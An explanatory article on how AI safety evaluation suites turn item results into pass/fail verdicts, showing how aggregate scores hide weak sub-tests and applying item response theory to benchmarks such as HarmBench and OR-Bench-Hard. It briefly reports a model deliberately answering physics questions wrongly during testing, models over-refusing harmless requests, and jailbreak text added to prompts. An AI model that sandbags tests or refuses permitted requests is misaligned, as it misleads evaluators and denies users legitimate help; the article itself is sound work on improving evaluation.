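# Pass criteria for multi-part AI safety evaluations, and the sub-test failures that a total score can hide

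## What a safety evaluation suite is and how it produces a verdict

An AI safety evaluation suite is a collection of tests that check whether an AI model behaves safely or has abilities that would make it dangerous. Developers run these suites before they release a model, and outside testers and government institutes run their own. A suite may contain thousands of test cases on subjects such as weapons, fraud, self-harm and private data. The people deciding on a release won't read thousands of responses, so the evaluator reduces the results to a few numbers, and often to a single verdict of pass or fail. This can hide a lot, including the fact that the model did very badly on one kind of test.

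### From one response to a verdict

The smallest unit of a suite is the item, a single test case such as a prompt or a task for an agent (a model that acts through tools like a browser or a command line). Suppose an item is a request for a message that would trick a pensioner into giving up her bank details. The model may refuse, comply, or do something in between, such as writing a vague message with a warning attached.

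A judge, which can be a person, a program or another language model, then decides whether the response passes. For agent tests, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists exact or approximate matching against an expected result, unit tests (small programs that check whether something works), and one or more language models acting as judges. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, 28 of which use fixed rules. A rule takes little computing power and treats the same response the same way every time, but a program that searches for "I can't help with that" will miss a refusal in other words. A language model can interpret the vague message with the warning, but it also makes mistakes.

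Sometimes a judge model gives no usable verdict. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models keep to the norms of research integrity, had two judge models assess 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 returned a valid verdict on 99.50% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.47%, leaving 979 without a valid verdict from Claude. Where both gave a verdict, they agreed 96.3% of the time. A model with Claude's share of missing verdicts and no failures otherwise would score 100% if the evaluator dropped the gaps, but about 95.5% if the evaluator counted them as failures.

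Each item is usually scored only as pass or fail, which leaves out how serious a failure was. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% reduce safety to pass/fail rates and ignore severity. In the fraud example, a clumsy half-answer and a ready-to-send scam could each count as one failed item.

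A sub-test is a group of items meant to test one hazard or behaviour, and its score is the share of its items that the model passes. If the suite has 100 fraud items and the model passes 97, its fraud score is 97%. The suite is the whole set of sub-tests behind the verdict, and the aggregate score is one number computed from all of them, usually a mean pass rate. Suites are commonly divided this way. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards*, a scheme for reporting evaluation results, that safety suites report results per risk category. They object to the habit of quoting only a model, a benchmark name and a score, arguing that this removes the detail needed to defend a claim about the model.

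Finally, the evaluator compares the aggregate score with a threshold, such as 95%, and the model passes if the score reaches it. But the threshold is only one part of the pass criterion, the full rule that turns results into pass or fail. The criterion must also specify how many times the evaluator runs each item, how to treat missing verdicts, and whether each sub-test has its own minimum score.

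### Two kinds of suite

A behaviour suite puts the model in situations where it could act badly and checks whether it does. The pensioner item belongs in this kind of suite. The model passes an item by behaving well, so a high score means safe conduct.

A dangerous-capability suite tests whether a model can do tasks that would be harmful in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a computer on a closed test network. A high score is a warning, so a model passes the suite by failing enough of the tasks to stay below a threshold. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) makes a related distinction between propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in some way, and expert capability assessment, which tests whether it can do specialised tasks at a professional level.

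Once scores are quoted outside their original report, it is easy to mix up whether higher or lower is better. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared format for storing evaluation results, therefore includes a field that records whether lower is better. It gives the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a measure of toxic output but poor on a measure of coding.

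The effect of a testing fault also depends on what the suite measures. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which a model scored below its real ability: models refused tasks and the grader recorded failures, tools broke, and in one case a model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly on purpose. In some agent benchmarks, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. In a dangerous-capability suite, each of these faults makes the model look safer than it is.

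From here on, a high score means safe conduct unless the text states otherwise.

### Two models and one threshold

Take a behaviour suite with ten sub-tests of 100 items each, and a pass at 95% overall. There are no other conditions.

Model A passes 99 items in each of nine sub-tests and 60 in the tenth. Its total is 891 + 60 = 951 items out of 1,000, or 95.1%, so it passes the suite.

Model B passes 94 items in every sub-test, which makes 940 out of 1,000, or 94.0%. Model B fails.

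A 95% threshold on 1,000 items allows up to 50 failures, wherever they occur. Model A passes with 49 failures, 40 of them in the tenth sub-test. Model B fails with 60, spread evenly at six per sub-test. Yet someone whose requests all resemble the tenth sub-test would get an unsafe response 40% of the time from Model A and 6% of the time from Model B.

Whether Model B is the safer model depends on what the tenth sub-test measures. If its items ask for help with explosives, few people would choose Model A, but if they test whether the model stays polite when users insult it, Model A may well be the better of the two. The problem with the 95% rule is that it gives the same verdicts in both cases.

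### How bad a hidden failure can get

Model A is not the worst case. To find the worst case, let the aggregate score be a weighted mean of the sub-test scores, with weights that add up to 1. Call the overall threshold *T*, pick one sub-test, and call its weight *w* and its score *s*. The weak sub-test gets the most cover when the model passes every item everywhere else. The other sub-tests then contribute 1 − *w* to the aggregate, and the suite passes if

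(1 − *w*) + *w* × *s* ≥ *T*

Solving for *s* gives

*s* ≥ 1 − (1 − *T*)/*w*

So if all of a model's failures fall in one sub-test, that sub-test's score can fall to 1 − (1 − *T*)/*w*, or to zero where that expression is negative, and the suite can still pass. Here 1 − *T* is the failure budget as a share of the whole suite, and dividing it by *w* converts it to a share of the one sub-test.

With ten equal sub-tests, *w* is 0.1, and a model can meet a 95% threshold with a score as low as 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 50% on one sub-test. With twenty equal sub-tests, it can fail every item on one hazard and still pass the suite. The table gives the lowest score a model can get on one sub-test and still pass the suite.

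| Equal sub-tests | *T* = 90% | *T* = 95% | *T* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Reading down a column shows that adding sub-tests to cover more hazards also allows a lower score on any one of them, unless the threshold rises as well. With 40 equal sub-tests and *T* = 95%, a model can score zero on two hazards and still pass.

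The bound assumes perfect scores on the other sub-tests, which real models seldom achieve. If the other sub-tests average *m* instead of 100%, the lowest passing score becomes (*T* − (1 − *w*) × *m*)/*w*. For Model A, with *m* at 99%, this is 59%, so Model A had exactly one item to spare. At *m* = 95%, the tenth sub-test has to reach 95% too. The rule therefore allows the lowest score on one sub-test when a model does very well on the others, which is also when its total looks most reassuring.

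The weight *w* determines how much a sub-test's failure lowers the total, and evaluators often set it without meaning to. If the aggregate is a plain pass rate over all items, a sub-test's weight is its share of the items. Twenty items on a rare but serious hazard, in a suite of 1,000, have a weight of 0.02, so a model can fail all twenty and still score 98%. If the aggregate is instead the mean of the sub-test scores, the weights depend on how the designer divided up the subject. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale from their average scores, acknowledges this problem in its own method: splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two amounts to doubling its weight. If fraud in the ten-part suite is divided into two sub-tests of 50 items, one for email and one for telephone scams, and the eleven scores are averaged, a model with perfect scores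 elsewhere needs at least 72.5% on fraud as a whole to pass, but only 45% on any other single hazard.

A model passes a dangerous-capability suite if its mean success rate is at or below a limit *C*. It can therefore pass while succeeding on a sub-test of weight *w* at a rate as high as *C*/*w*, up to 100%. With ten equally weighted sub-tests and a limit of 10%, a model that solves every task in one dangerous field and none in the other nine still passes.

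### The complaint about aggregate scores, and what has changed

The best-known statement of this problem in AI evaluation is *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a short policy article in *Science* by Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023). Their main example came from a 2018 study of a system that classified faces as male or female. The system was right 90% of the time overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Burnell and colleagues added that the 90% depended on the mix of faces in the test, and that the same system would have a much higher accuracy if tested only on light-skinned faces.

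Burnell and colleagues also complained that outsiders could rarely do such a breakdown themselves, because researchers did not publish results item by item. They cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They wrote that some researchers feared others would find flaws in their systems or beat them to a discovery. They asked researchers to publish every system's result on every item, and cited a large benchmark, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), as proof that this was possible.

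Item-level reporting has since become more common in places. Kirgis and colleagues report that logs have begun to appear alongside the scores for three prominent tests of agents, SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Public archives have also grown. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents one with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

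The same paper describes item-level data as "rarely shared and analyzed", even though every benchmark run produces it, and says evaluators routinely discard it once they have the aggregate. Batzner and colleagues also call it rare, and their format makes item-level records optional, presumably because requiring them would exclude most existing results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources that claim a compressed model is equivalent to the original. None released the item-level results needed to check the claim, though three released such results for other tasks. According to the audit, the missing file would take up a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand items.

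These counts measure different things from the 4% figure, and none of them is a survey of safety suites, so they do not show a trend. Safety suites may well do worse, because their items can be hazardous to publish and public items can end up in a later model's training data. A more basic gap is that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

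A reader who has only the total can still apply the bound by substituting the published score for *T*. A score of 96% over twelve equal sub-tests is compatible with 52% on one of them. Only the sub-test scores can show whether the model actually did that badly on any hazard.

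## Finding the failures that a total score conceals

A list of sub-test scores would have revealed Model A's failure immediately, but other failures don't show up in such a list. A sub-test with a good score can still contain a handful of failed items. A failure can also be missing from the total because the model improved by the same amount elsewhere, or because nobody judged it. Researchers have found all three problems in real results, and each needs its own check.

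### Dilution

Model A's failure is a case of dilution, in which the weak sub-test has too little weight to lower the average much. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, found many such cases in tests of commercial models run in May and June 2025. Software wrote 25 adversarial prompts for each of ten safety domains, such as self-harm and hate speech, and a judge model marked the responses as safe or unsafe. The mean score over all models and domains was 73.2%, but scores for individual models on individual domains ranged from 8.7% to 100%.

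The top model, Claude Haiku 3.5, averaged 86.2% across ten domains but scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation (10 of 22 items). It averaged 90.7% on the other nine domains, so failing more than half of one domain lowered its overall average by about four and a half points. Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 86.0%, but its lowest domain score was 31.8%, nearly 14 points below Claude Haiku 3.5's lowest.

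Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date. There were also reasons to discount the privacy result at the time. Contreras's company sells the software that wrote the prompts and judged the answers. The test also counted any impersonation of a public figure as a violation, though Contreras concedes that developers may regard such impersonations as satire. The 20 models averaged 24.3% on privacy, which could mean that they handled it badly or that the policy was stricter than the one their developers had trained them to follow. Someone who sees only the 86.2% wouldn't know there was a low privacy score to investigate.

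*SSP-Bench* (2026) has a newer table of the same kind, which gives the share of unsafe responses in nine harm categories. GPT-5 responded unsafely to 3.05% of the prompts overall, but to 15.28% in one category. Claude 4.5's overall rate was more than twice as high, at 6.79%, but its rate in that category was only 5.56%. All the available rates for the category match whole numbers of failures out of 72 prompts, so GPT-5 probably failed on 11 prompts and Claude 4.5 on four. Counts this small have a large sampling error, which the section on thresholds and sample sizes covers.

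The table lists the nine categories from highest to lowest average failure rate, and GPT-5's worst category is seventh. Because the tested models as a group did better in that category than in most others, an evaluator who looked closely only at the categories known to be difficult would have missed GPT-5's failures there.

Evaluators can check for dilution by listing every sub-test score and looking at the lowest, but this works only if the sub-tests separate the kinds of cases the model handles badly from those it handles well. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of agents in risky situations, compares cases where the agent has a safe way to do what the user wants with cases where it has none and should hold back or intervene. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4–7.4% of the cases with a safe route and in 26.8–40.0% of those without one. The gap appeared in all 20 models and remained when only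 408 matched pairs of cases were compared. A suite that sorts its items by hazard, such as fraud or weapons, would probably mix both kinds of case in every sub-test. The sub-test scores might then be similar and hide the model's higher failure rate in cases without a safe route.

Sub-test scores also leave out severity. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest mean unsafe rate of seven risk categories, at 18.27%, and so would rank as the safest by that measure. But the same category had the highest rate of violations that gave the user highly actionable help, at 13.28%.

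### Concentration

A sub-test score is itself an average, and a few items can account for a large part of the failures in it. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models work through 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, in workspaces full of files. For most tasks, a judge model checked the result against a list of criteria, some about correctness and others about safety, such as whether the agent kept private information out of an email. Each task had 531 runs, counting the different models, the different software around them, three levels of reasoning effort and repeated attempts.

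The agents met individual safety criteria 94.0% of the time, but that average hides ten criteria, out of 362, that account for 39.0% of the failures. If each criterion had the same number of verdicts, a 6% failure rate means about 21.7 failures each time all 362 are judged once. The ten criteria account for about 8.5 of those failures, so agents failed these ten about 85% of the time and the other 352 less than 4% of the time.

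Some of the agents' failures are less serious than they sound. On the tasks that Koc and colleagues chose for public release, the safety criterion with the most failures requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered, and 422 of 531 submissions (79.5%) failed it. But an answer that never mentions the pickup also fails. They judge that the same is true of six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in these tasks, so these criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete.

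In a task about freight charges, 214 of 531 submissions (40.3%) recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. These failures are harder to explain away because an agent could not fail that criterion by saying nothing.

Some of the recorded failures may also be mistakes by the judge. When human annotators regraded a sample of its verdicts on safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. Seventeen is a small sample, but the disagreement is a good reason to read the failed responses before drawing conclusions from how many there are.

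The failure rate also depends on whether you count criteria or runs. Agents met 94% of safety criteria, but a run usually has to meet several, and 15.7% of all runs, or about one in six, failed at least one. Both figures are fair summaries of the same results.

An evaluator can rank the items by number of failures and read the top of the list to see where failures are concentrated. This can also reveal a weak group that nobody had thought to make a sub-test. *BoardSafety* (2026) asks models whether an operation on an electronic development board is safe. All six models tested got the same 27 items wrong, and 26 of those lacked the information needed for a verdict, so the right answer was that there wasn't enough information. Such items make up 13.8% of the benchmark, and the models scored between 0% and 19.5% on them. A model could fail all of them and still score 86% overall.

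When a response has to pass several checks in sequence, it also helps to know which one it failed first. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for judging the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. A recommendation may rest on a faulty sensor reading, exceed the authority the operator has given the system, and put the plant in a dangerous state. Misra and colleagues want reports to separate the first failed check from the complete list, because a single recommendation can have several independent defects. If most failed cases start with a faulty reading, the developer has one problem to fix, even though the full list shows failures of every kind.

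### Cancellation

A gain in one place can offset a loss in another and leave the total unchanged. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. The models resisted it in 33.8% of their direct answers and in 34.5% of their answers across all four set-ups. Going by those two figures, scaffolds make almost no difference to sycophancy.

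With a scaffold called map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8 on the same items. An earlier post on the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reports that Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, which narrowed the gap between them from 38 points to 2.4.

The scaffold may have changed the test as well as the models' behaviour. Map-reduce has the model split a question into parts, answer each part, and combine the answers. This usually dropped the multiple-choice options, which turned the parts into open questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy when they answered the same items as open questions, though with a different scoring method. The change in format would fit Llama 4's gain but not Opus's loss. Gringras built the test software mainly with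 Opus 4.6, and asks for a replication by a team that uses another model.

Gringras also estimated how reliable a single score combining the four benchmarks would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The earlier post reported 0.000 and concluded that no combined score could be reliable. The paper's interval is too wide to support that conclusion, but it does support Gringras's more modest advice against basing a release decision on a combined score whose reliability is this uncertain.

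These averages cover several models, while an evaluator deciding on a release usually has one. A single model's gains and losses can offset each other between sub-tests, or between the items of one sub-test. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, gives an extreme example. It compares the model with a rival, Tucano2-qwen, on over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Each model wrongly refused 17 of 184 requests (9.2%), but they never refused the same request.

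If these had been the old and new versions of one product, the score would not have moved, but users would have found the new version refusing 17 harmless requests that the old one answered. A significance test would have missed the change too. Menezes and colleagues used McNemar's test, a common choice when two models answer the same items. It checks whether the number of items that only the first model failed differs from the number that only the second failed by more than chance would explain. With 17 on each side, the p-value is 1.000, so the test detects no difference. The evaluator has to compare the lists of failed items to find cancellation.

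Mixing harmful and harmless requests in one sub-test can also make opposite results cancel out within a single score, as the next section explains.

### Lost items

A total score can omit items that were never scored. Menezes and colleagues also used a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality in which a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10. Six of its items concern safety. The judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six for every model in the comparison, whatever the response contained. The reporting script averaged the other four and printed the result as the safety score. The team searched their older reports and found the same gap in all eight that had used the test.

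The judge's refusals were easy to overlook because its provider returns a refusal as a normal, successful reply with a special code, so no error appears. Manacá averaged 9.00 on the four items that the judge did score. Its average across all six would have been 6.33 if the two missing scores had been 1, and 9.33 if they had been 10. The report's main claim about safety rests on a separate set of 218 items, so the missing scores don't affect it.

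A judge that refuses to score some responses tends to refuse on the most sensitive material, so the missing scores can collect in the sub-tests where a failure would be most serious. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items in each cell of the table and count the judge's refusals for each model. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for safety controls, is stricter. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 no primary composite score because they had no judged responses in one of its risk domains.

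Counting every gap as a failure groups runs in which the agent did something unsafe with runs in which it produced nothing. In the tests by Koc and colleagues, 711 runs failed every criterion of their task, and Koc and colleagues class these as runs that left no files. They count as safety failures wherever the task has safety criteria, although an agent that produces nothing has not recommended a wrong payment. Without them, the share of Gemini 4 Carbon's runs with a safety failure drops from 20.6% to 15.8%. For 170 of the 362 safety criteria, these empty runs are the only failures. This rule is cautious for a pass criterion in a behaviour suite, but anyone who wants to know what a model does wrong should look at the empty runs separately.

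Gringras gives an example of how to account fully for missing results. The study collected 62,808 records and analysed 60,112. The 2,696 left out were 625 empty responses, 5 that the judge could not score, 66 with a prompt that belonged to another item, and 2,000 sycophancy records from the wrong version of Gemini. The earlier post still included those 2,000 and gave 29.2% as the direct result for sycophancy. Gemini had scored 6.0%, so leaving it out raised the figure to 33.8%. This change is larger than the difference between direct answers and all four set-ups together.

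### Inspecting a result in order

The checks work best in a fixed order, because a wrong item count makes every score that depends on it unreliable. The example here is Model A from the previous section, with a few invented details added where its two kinds of score are not enough.

Evaluators can find some of these failures by **counting the missing results** in each sub-test and noting why each one is missing. Model A has a verdict on all 1,000 items, with 951 passes and 49 failures. If the judge had refused to score 20 of the 40 unsafe responses in the tenth sub-test, and the evaluator had dropped them, that sub-test's pass rate would have risen from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), and the total from 95.1% to 97.0%.

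**Listing the sub-test scores with their item counts can reveal a failure that the total hides.** Model A scored 99 out of 100 on nine sub-tests and 60 out of 100 on the other. The counts matter because 60% of five items would be much weaker evidence than 60% of a hundred. If the items carry other labels, such as whether the agent had a safe way to do the task, a second list by those labels takes almost no extra work.

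Reading the lowest sub-test score before the mean is enough to catch the failure that averaging hides in Model A's results. The model's lowest score is 60%, 39 points below its next-lowest.

With several runs or several models, the evaluator can rank the items by how many times each was failed. Model A had only one run per item, so each failed item has one failure, and someone has to read the 49 failed responses and group them by what they have in common. Suppose that 45 of the 100 items in the tenth sub-test present the request as part of a story, and that Model A fails 36 of these and only 4 of the other 55. It then fails 80% of the story items and about 7% of the rest, so the developer can start with the story items. Whoever reads the responses can also catch mistakes by the judge and spot items that a model can fail by leaving something out.

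Comparing a model with its predecessor item by item can reveal failures that the total score conceals. If the predecessor passed 95 items in each of the first nine sub-tests and 96 in the tenth, its total would also be 951. The table shows the simplest set of changes in item results between the two models.

| | Passed by previous model | Passed by Model A | Newly passed | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
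| Sub-tests 1–9 (900 items) | 855 | 891 | 36 | 0 |
| Sub-test 10 (100 items) | 96 | 60 | 0 | 36 |
| Whole suite | 951 | 951 | 36 | 36 |

Both models score 95.1%, and McNemar's test on the whole suite would again return a p-value of 1. But Model A now gives unsafe responses to 36 requests that its predecessor handled safely, all concerning the same hazard. In a real comparison, some of the changes would be noise, since a model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. The evaluator should run the 36 items several more times on both models before calling the change a regression.

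## Deciding which behaviours need a score of their own

Model A's weakness showed up in the scores because those 100 items had their own sub-test. If the designer had spread them evenly across the other sub-tests, Model A would have scored about 95% on each one. Even a 90% floor, the minimum score required on every sub-test for the suite to pass, would then have missed the weakness.

So the designer has to divide the suite before setting any floors. Designers usually divide it by hazard, but they can also divide it by severity or use statistics to find which items models tend to pass or fail together.

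### Dividing by hazard or by severity

Hazards are a natural choice because developers organise their own rules by hazard. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a public leaderboard from Stanford, based its six risk categories (violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception) on developers' acceptable-use policies. But the leaderboard reports a score for each of five existing benchmarks, not for each category, and its total is the unweighted mean of those five scores. Four of the benchmarks contain items on violence, so anyone who wanted to set a minimum score for violence would have to work from the individual items.

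Hazard labels also leave out how a request reaches the model. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and again on a version with text added to get past a model's safeguards. Claude 3 Haiku was safer than GPT-4o mini on the plain requests (0.913 against 0.849) but less safe when the text was added (0.625 against 0.765).

Dividing behaviours by severity groups the worst failures together, whatever their subject. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, is close to such a grouping. It has 100 short, blunt requests on subjects including self-harm, physical harm and child sexual abuse material, and Kaiyom and colleagues use it as a "lower-bound" test on obviously harmful requests. Two of the models they tested, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B-Chat, refused every request except one, which asked for an email persuading strangers to send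 the writer money.

If the designer allowed no failures in the severe group, both models would fail because of a begging email. That might be the right verdict, but it is probably not what the designer intended. Such a strict rule only makes sense if someone has checked each item in the group and removed any that wouldn't justify stopping a release. People will disagree about some of the items, and few may be left.

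Items under one label may measure quite different behaviours, whichever labels the designer picks. The designer needs results from many models to find out whether they do.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate both how able the test takers are and how hard the items are from one table of results. In safety testing, the test takers are AI models, and "ability" means a tendency to pass. An AI model that refuses more harmful requests has a higher ability on a refusal test, even if it is no cleverer.

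The version that matters most here has two parameters for each item:

P(pass) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's ability is *θ*, where 0 is roughly the average of the tested models. The item's difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply that chance changes as ability moves away from *b*.

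If the pensioner item, the request for a scam message, has *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, a model with an ability of 1 passes half the time. A model with an ability of 2 passes 88% of the time, which is σ(2), and one with an ability of 0 passes 12% of the time, which is σ(−2). If *a* were only 0.5, the last two figures would be 62% and 38%. The item would be just as difficult, but an evaluator would learn much less from it about which model is safer.

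Statisticians use an item's information, *a*²P(1 − P), to measure how much the item helps to estimate a model's ability. With *a* = 2, the fraud item has an information of 1 for the model that passes half the time. For a very safe model with an ability of 4, the chance of passing is 99.75% and the information is about 0.01.

The software estimates all the values together by finding those that best fit the observed passes and failures. The restriction that matters for dividing a suite is that each model has only one *θ*. If some models do well on fraud and badly on privacy, and others do the reverse, a single *θ* per model can't predict both results. The analyst can then give each model several abilities and check whether the predictions improve.

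Comparing pass rates isn't enough to decide which behaviours need their own score. Models may pass 90% of fraud items and 60% of privacy items simply because the privacy items are harder. Item response theory estimates difficulty separately, so the analyst can account for it and see whether any pattern remains.

### Eight benchmarks and more than one kind of safety

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight abilities. They then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations between the abilities. This analysis covered the 134 models that had a valid verdict on every item they kept.

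One factor explains 47% of the variance between model abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. If all eight benchmarks measured a single property, safety, one factor should have explained most of the variance. The third factor is less certain because some of the statistical criteria favour two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" factors as a robust result.

One factor is called refusal strictness. Models with a high ability on HarmBench also tend to have a high ability on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (the correlation is 0.89). Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, where a model does well by answering. So the models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

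A mean over these three benchmarks mixes refusal of harmful requests with over-refusal. Suppose a developer makes a model stricter, and it gains 15 points on each of the harmful sets but loses 20 on OR-Bench-Hard. The mean rises by (15 + 15 − 20)/3, or 3.3 points, although the model now refuses another one in five of the harmless requests. With only one harmful set, the mean would have fallen by 2.5 points, so whether the change looks like progress depends on how many similar benchmarks the designer included.

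Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes the three scores more consistent, raising their average correlation from −0.18 to 0.78. But the combined score then measures strictness, and a model that refused every request would get full marks. For a pass criterion, it is better to score over-refusal separately so that the designer can set a limit on it.

The same problem can occur within one benchmark. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and the headline measure, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower. A separate score for the safe records would expose such a program, because it would get every one of them wrong.

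The other two factors are harder to interpret. One combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. The other combines AdvBench, also a set of harmful requests, with the health benchmark Health-ORSC. A reader going by the descriptions would have grouped Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench with HarmBench.

Some of the separation between the factors could come from the scoring, because the factors line up with the type of judge. All four benchmarks in the strictness group use a language model as judge. AdvBench and Health-ORSC both search the response for fixed strings, while Do-Not-Answer uses a classifier and TruthfulQA measures text similarity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries that still need validation. Before giving such a group its own minimum score, a designer could score all the responses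 with one judge and check whether the same benchmarks still group together.

### HELM Safety and the HarmBench audit

HELM Safety's mean also suffers from saturation. Nearly every model passes nearly every item in some of its benchmarks, so scores on those benchmarks no longer distinguish the models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the leaderboard's item results for 81 models, counting a response as a pass only if both judge models gave it a perfect score. Average pass rates were still between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of the four datasets that test refusal of harmful requests, and 0.67 on the fourth, HarmBench.

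Saturated datasets raise the mean and make the remaining differences between models look smaller. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 on HarmBench and Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.451, but that gap of 0.53 changes a five-part mean by less than 0.11. Kaiyom and colleagues saw signs of saturation at the time and called for harder benchmarks. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software behind the leaderboard went into maintenance mode in June 2026, so replacements there seem unlikely.

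HarmBench was the only one of the four with enough variation for Stewart and colleagues to analyse. They used 398 items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 "contextual" items that embed the request in a longer scenario, and 100 that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and tried to predict the hidden ones.

They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. Always predicting a 67% chance of passing would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

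| Statistical model | Abilities per AI model | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch (same discrimination for every item) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 |
| Rasch, three named factors | 3 | 0.263 |
| Two-parameter, three named factors | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, seven hazards | 7 | 0.255 |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case against a single score. The simpler Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model in which every item has the same discrimination, so the two-parameter model should fit the data at least as well. It fit worse here, even on the results used for fitting, which suggests that something went wrong in the estimation.

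The fairer comparison is between 0.322, the best score with one ability, and 0.258, the score with three. The typical prediction gave the actual outcome a 72% chance with one ability and a 77% chance with three. The improvement is modest but consistent, since the model with three abilities did better in all five random divisions of the data.

The copyright items seem to cause much of it. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that never memorised the text can pass without refusing anything. Ability on the copyright items correlates at only 0.451 with ability on direct requests and 0.603 with ability on contextual requests, while abilities on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785.

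When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison, separating direct from contextual requests still helped every time, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. The evidence for giving copyright its own score is therefore much stronger than the evidence for scoring direct and contextual requests separately.

The effect on the HarmBench score can be large. A model that refuses all 298 other requests but reproduces all 100 protected texts scores 75%, the same as a model that has memorised none of the texts but helps with 100 of the harmful requests.

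Stewart and colleagues also tested whether the score measures different developers' models in the same way. If HarmBench measured one ability, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same ability should have the same chance of passing any given item. They grouped 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models into bands of similar overall ability and compared the two developers' models within each band. Thirteen items showed a difference between the developers too large to attribute to chance. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright items, only one item showed such a difference.

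Using a single score can by itself produce differences like this. Suppose one developer's models reliably refuse harmful requests but reproduce copyrighted text, and another's do the opposite. A model from each developer may have the same total score and still differ on every copyright item. Comparing models with the same copyright ability removes the difference.

But the narrower matching can also hide real differences between developers, because the ability estimates come from the same items being tested. Stewart and colleagues leave this possibility open. The comparison is also small, with 32 models spread over three bands.

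### Whether separate hazards need separate scores

These results support separate scores for refusal, over-refusal and copyright. It is much less clear from them whether fraud, weapons and self-harm need their own scores. In the HarmBench audit, dividing the items into seven hazards predicted the hidden results barely better than the three named factors did.

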